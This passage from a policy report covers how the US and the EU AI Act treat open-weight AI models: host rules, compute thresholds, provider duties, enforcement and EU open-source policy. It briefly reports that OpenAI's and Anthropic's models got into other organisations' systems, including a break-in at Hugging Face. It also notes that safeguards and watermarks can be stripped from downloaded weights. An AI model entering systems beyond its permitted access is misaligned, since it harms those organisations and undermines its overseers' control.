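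The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, so it doesn't stop them from downloading the company's model weights. American companies have kept using Z.ai's GLM models since it was listed in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu, although Axios' source said that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* calls the idea a puzzling use of export controls on imports. A listing could still hurt Moonshot by making it harder for the company to buy American technology, and Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with it, but neither would change how K3 runs on an American company's own server.

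The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). Procurement rules of this kind are easier to enforce, because the government can refuse to pay a contractor that breaks them. But it is hard to know what to exclude, because code that a start-up writes with a Chinese model today may end up in a defence contractor's product years later. The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in each product, would help identify models in finished software but not code that a model once wrote.

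Requiring disclosure is the least burdensome option, but it also depends on knowing which base model a product uses. A company that bought Composer 2 before anyone identified its base model would not have known what to disclose. Officials would also have to decide whether a heavily retrained Qwen still counts as Chinese. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that labels are meaningless unless the government also publishes good evaluations. That seems right, because a guest who learns that Airbnb uses Qwen still can't tell whether its assistant is safe.

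### Hosts as the point of control

Hosts are the easiest companies to regulate. A few dozen each serve thousands of customers, they know which models they run, and they can remove one in a day. A rule for hosts would also affect most users of the largest models, since few organisations can afford to run a model like K3 themselves.

American hosts promise little about the Chinese models they offer. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider, among a group that includes Amazon and Google, that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves safety checks to the customer. K3's licence raises another concern, because customers might never see the terms of a large host's agreement with Moonshot.

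The executive order that the White House shelved would have required hosts to guarantee the security of Chinese models. No host could honestly guarantee that any large language model is secure, so most would probably have stopped offering the Chinese ones. Customers with enough money could then have rented chips and run the weights themselves, but smaller ones would have had to move to a host abroad or to another model.

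The former official proposes a slower route, in which CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would write standards for measurable properties such as resistance to prompt injection. Hosts and large customers would adopt the standards voluntarily, and federal contracts would later require them, as happened with the institute's standard for protecting sensitive government information. The standards would also apply to American models, though the official expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing.

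The Commerce Department would only then use its powers over foreign communications technology to bar American companies from hosting models that failed, or from sending requests to Chinese APIs. In 2024 it used these powers to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it used them to ban a whole category, connected-car technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The Kaspersky reasoning fits Moonshot's API much better than K3's weights, because antivirus software sends data to its maker and receives updates from it, while a downloaded model does neither.

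*Regulate, Don’t Ban* proposes making tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks a condition of selling any highly capable model in the United States. China already requires developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the public there, although it mainly checks political content. Moonshot might refuse to take part, but CAISI could test K3 anyway once the weights were public. If later tests revealed a flaw, the government could order hosts to withdraw the model, but private copies would stay in use.

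### What the companies and politicians want

More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. They argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control of their own data. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China, although K3 had prompted it, so the signatories have not said whether they would accept rules that apply only to Chinese models.

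Many of the signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Fireworks hosts them, and DoorDash uses Chinese ones. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed a few days late. Anthropic was the most prominent absentee.

David Sacks, now an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, those developers or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. OpenAI signed the letter, and its co-founder Greg Brockman denied taking part in talks about banning Chinese open models. Both points count somewhat against these claims, but neither rules out lobbying by others. Sacks does not dispute that Chinese developers copy, and in 2025 he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek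 had distilled OpenAI's models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a July post that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not make anyone safer, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are open.

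Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes him as wanting to regulate "chokepoints". He rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and treatments would take years. Chip controls and action on distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so he also has a commercial interest in them.

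*Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests that Anthropic's policy would lead to a ban on Chinese models based on unproven accusations. That goes beyond what Amodei wrote, but he did not specify what a crackdown on distillation would involve, and it could include sanctions. The essay supports his call for mandatory testing.

The former State Department official agrees with Amodei about chips and distillation but would also restrict hosts, which Amodei does not propose. Khawam (2026), in the Lawfare essay *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. Chip controls can slow the training of K3's successors, but for K3 itself they can only limit how many copies its users can run.

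### How Amodei's November proposals would treat open weights

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace progress at the frontier. None is specific to open weights, and their effect on open models would depend mainly on the testing and pacing rules. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI* that a government agency could block a model's release, or even its training, if the model's capabilities crossed a threshold without safety and security to match.

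Most open models would probably be unaffected, because they are well below the frontier. A developer that wanted to publish a frontier model could find the condition about matching safety very hard to meet. A closed developer can point to its filters, monitoring and power to suspend accounts, but none of these would restrain people who run downloaded weights. A rule that formally treats open and closed models alike could therefore amount to a ban on open release above the threshold, unless developers find safeguards that survive retraining. That outcome would be consistent with Amodei's view in July that tests should decide whether an open model is too dangerous to release.

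An American law could stop Meta or Amazon, but not Moonshot, from publishing such a model. If Moonshot published one, American companies could still download it unless Congress also passed rules for hosts or users. The law might then make American companies more reliant on Chinese models, the opposite of what the House chairmen want. Amodei wrote in July that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it is in China's interest too.

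Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the two Republican chairmen will lose their chairmanships before they can act on most of their recommendations. Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, according to Parekh. It would need President Trump's signature, and his administration deliberately left open models out of its own framework in August.

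## The EU AI Act's rules for open-weight models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules of the kind that American politicians are still debating. It gives developers of most open-weight models fewer duties than developers of closed ones. But developers of the strongest open models have the same safety duties as Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of those duties are hard or impossible to carry out once the weights are public. The EU is also promoting open source to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

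The relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. They have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, but WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the amendment did not change these enforcement powers.

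### What developers must do

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. As a rule, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is low enough that a small model can exceed it if trained on enough data. One of the Commission's examples, a language model with only 600 million parameters, does so because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

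| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
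| Notify the Commission, test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The Act waives the first three duties for open models because publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use already makes a model fairly transparent. The Act still requires the copyright policy and the summary because weights reveal little about training data.

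Many developers may be neglecting the training-data summary. According to EuroProspects, a website on European affairs, 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences, but only 12% come with basic information about their training data. EuroProspects takes this as a sign that the models are not truly open source. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a developer that discloses nothing about its data can still qualify for the waiver, even though it breaks the separate rule on summaries.

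The waiver does not cover models with systemic risk. Such risks are specific to the most capable models and could seriously affect the EU market, public health, security or fundamental rights. An open licence helps outsiders inspect these models but does not make them less dangerous.

### Which licences qualify

A qualifying licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. It may require users to credit the developer or to keep the same terms if they redistribute the model. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. Developers may verify users' identities for security reasons, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin.

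The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including restrictions to non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, and extra licensing requirements for companies with more than a certain number of users. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences should therefore qualify. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly does not, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and the licences for Poland's "nc" models do not either. Kimi K2's status is less clear. Its licence required very large products to display the model's name, which resembles a permitted request for credit but depends on the product's scale.

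The developer also must not make money from the model indirectly, for instance by offering it only on its own paid platform. It may sell optional services alongside a free download. But a developer that sells API access before publishing the weights cannot claim the waiver until it publishes them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, so it would have needed full documentation to offer the model in the EU before the weights were public.

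### The compute test for systemic risk

The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The approximation used above for Apertus gives:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

K2 is therefore at about 30% of the threshold. The Commission's formula uses total parameters because it is offered only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it to K2's 1 trillion total parameters would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, far over the threshold. Active parameters are the better choice for a mixture-of-experts model because the Commission's more general method counts the operations actually performed in training.

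The same formula shows how many training tokens would bring some 2026 models to the threshold:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 32 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 104 trillion |

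K3 is very probably over the threshold. Even if Moonshot used no more tokens than for K2, training on them would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just short of the threshold, and developers must also count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including data they discard. GLM-5.3 could well be under the threshold, although CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Even then, the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

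A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption. As with marginal risk, the baseline for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, so a model could escape the strictest duties merely because others have overtaken it.

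### When a company that adapts a model becomes its provider

These duties fall on a model's provider, normally the company that develops it and releases it under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

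Most adaptations fall far below the Commission's limit. AI Singapore's version of Qwen3-32B added about 0.3% to the original training. Cursor's Composer 2 is an exception. A Cursor employee estimated that the company's own training of the model took about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the limit. If Cursor sells Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the model's provider there.

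Composer 2 may even count as a systemic risk, because a developer that starts from existing weights must include the computing behind them. If Kimi K2.5 took as much computing as K2, the total for Composer 2 is:

4 × 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This figure is only just over the threshold and is based on one employee's rough estimate. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30% in such figures.

If a company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. The continued pretraining of SEA-LION v4.8 took 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, well below both limits. A company that does become a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

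Removing a model's safeguards is an important change, but it takes very little training, so the amount of computing used is a poor guide to it. Someone who removes them would normally not become the provider, although the Commission could decide otherwise because its one-third test is only indicative. Unless it does, the original developer would remain responsible under the Act for a model it no longer controls.

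### Who answers for a foreign developer's model

A developer can have duties under the Act even if it has no office in the EU. It becomes a provider when it makes a model available there, whether through an API, a download or another company's product. If it uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the developer, not Hugging Face, is the provider.

Developers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative in the EU who can answer to the AI Office. The open-source waiver removes this duty, so if a small laboratory abroad releases a model under Apache 2.0 without publishing a summary of its training data, it may have nobody in the EU to explain the omission. The AI Office could still fine the laboratory, but might struggle to collect the money.

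A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly barring distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the provider. A Danish software firm in that position would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen, so it would probably do better to choose another model.

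### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand information, test models, require developers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the office prefers to begin with informal technical talks.

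Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The AI Office mainly checks whether developers that sign the code keep to it. Developers that don't sign must explain how else they comply and can expect more questions. The Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed.

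The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to have their documents ready and a representative in place.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the EU AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the questioning followed incidents in which the companies' models got into other organisations' systems, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

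Both companies mainly sell closed models. The clearest sign that the EU AI Office was paying attention to an open-weight developer comes from MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*, which cites an internal document showing that the office was monitoring DeepSeek closely. The office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a count of about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

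### Duties that continue after release

Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Moonshot could answer the question about monitoring for its own API, but not for copies of K3 on other companies' servers.

The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including while people use it. The developer of an open-weight model can keep testing its own copy, but it can report serious incidents only if someone tells it about them, and it cannot recall every copy. Protecting the weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

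Tse and colleagues find that many risk-management procedures assume a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. They recommend stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models, because the developer cannot rely on controls after release. That seems the most sensible way to apply the Act as well, but the few protections that remain after release are still unreliable. The guidelines don't settle whether the AI Office should be lenient and accept thorough tests, or be strict and conclude that developers cannot lawfully publish the weights of the strongest models.

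The labelling rules have a similar weakness. Since August 2026, companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that open-source systems are not exempt from the Act's transparency rules. But as Tse and colleagues point out, people who run open weights themselves can leave out the marks, or fine-tune the model to remove any that are built into it.

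### Open source and technological sovereignty

The Commission's sovereignty plan of 3 June 2026 promotes open source to reduce foreign dependence. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) says the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The package includes a proposed law on chips and another on cloud computing and AI. The cloud and AI law would require governments to assess the risks of relying on foreign suppliers and choose European alternatives where necessary.

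The open-source strategy covers AI models as well as ordinary software. The European Commission plans to measure the strategy's progress partly by the share of EU-funded digital projects that produce open-source software or open models. A companion measure tracks how many funding calls include open models. Neither measure reflects whether the models are safe to release.

Open source also accounts for a small share of the planned funding. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of €2 billion over seven years for open source, €120 billion for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centres. Most of these figures are sums the Commission hopes to mobilise from public and private sources.

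Open-source groups welcomed the package. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, staff of OpenForum Europe, which has campaigned for open source for 23 years, call it a landmark. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* praises the Commission for treating open source as a foundation of European autonomy, not merely a cheaper alternative. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was pleased that the strategy addressed its request for money to maintain existing software. These arguments draw on open-source software, where developers can fix flaws in public and most users want the fixes, so they apply less well to a model whose safeguards some users want to remove.

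Safety advocates may also favour this support. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, CFG, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced technology, says the EU should use its roughly €2 trillion a year of public procurement to support European developers of open-weight models. But it warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependence with another, and it opposes requiring open models where closed ones are materially better. Like Özcan and colleagues, CFG favours tiered release. For dangerous fields such as biology, it suggests controlling the specialised data needed to adapt a model, which may be harder to get than the model itself.

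For now, the two policies conflict over only a few models. Most open models useful to a European ministry or small company are well below the threshold, and Apertus, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, is below it too. The conflict will grow if the EU's industrial policy succeeds. The Commission wants planned "AI gigafactories" to train a new generation of European models. A European developer that used one to train a leading open model would be doing what the sovereignty package encourages, but before publishing the weights it would have to satisfy the AI Office that the model's risks were acceptable even after other people had removed its safeguards.
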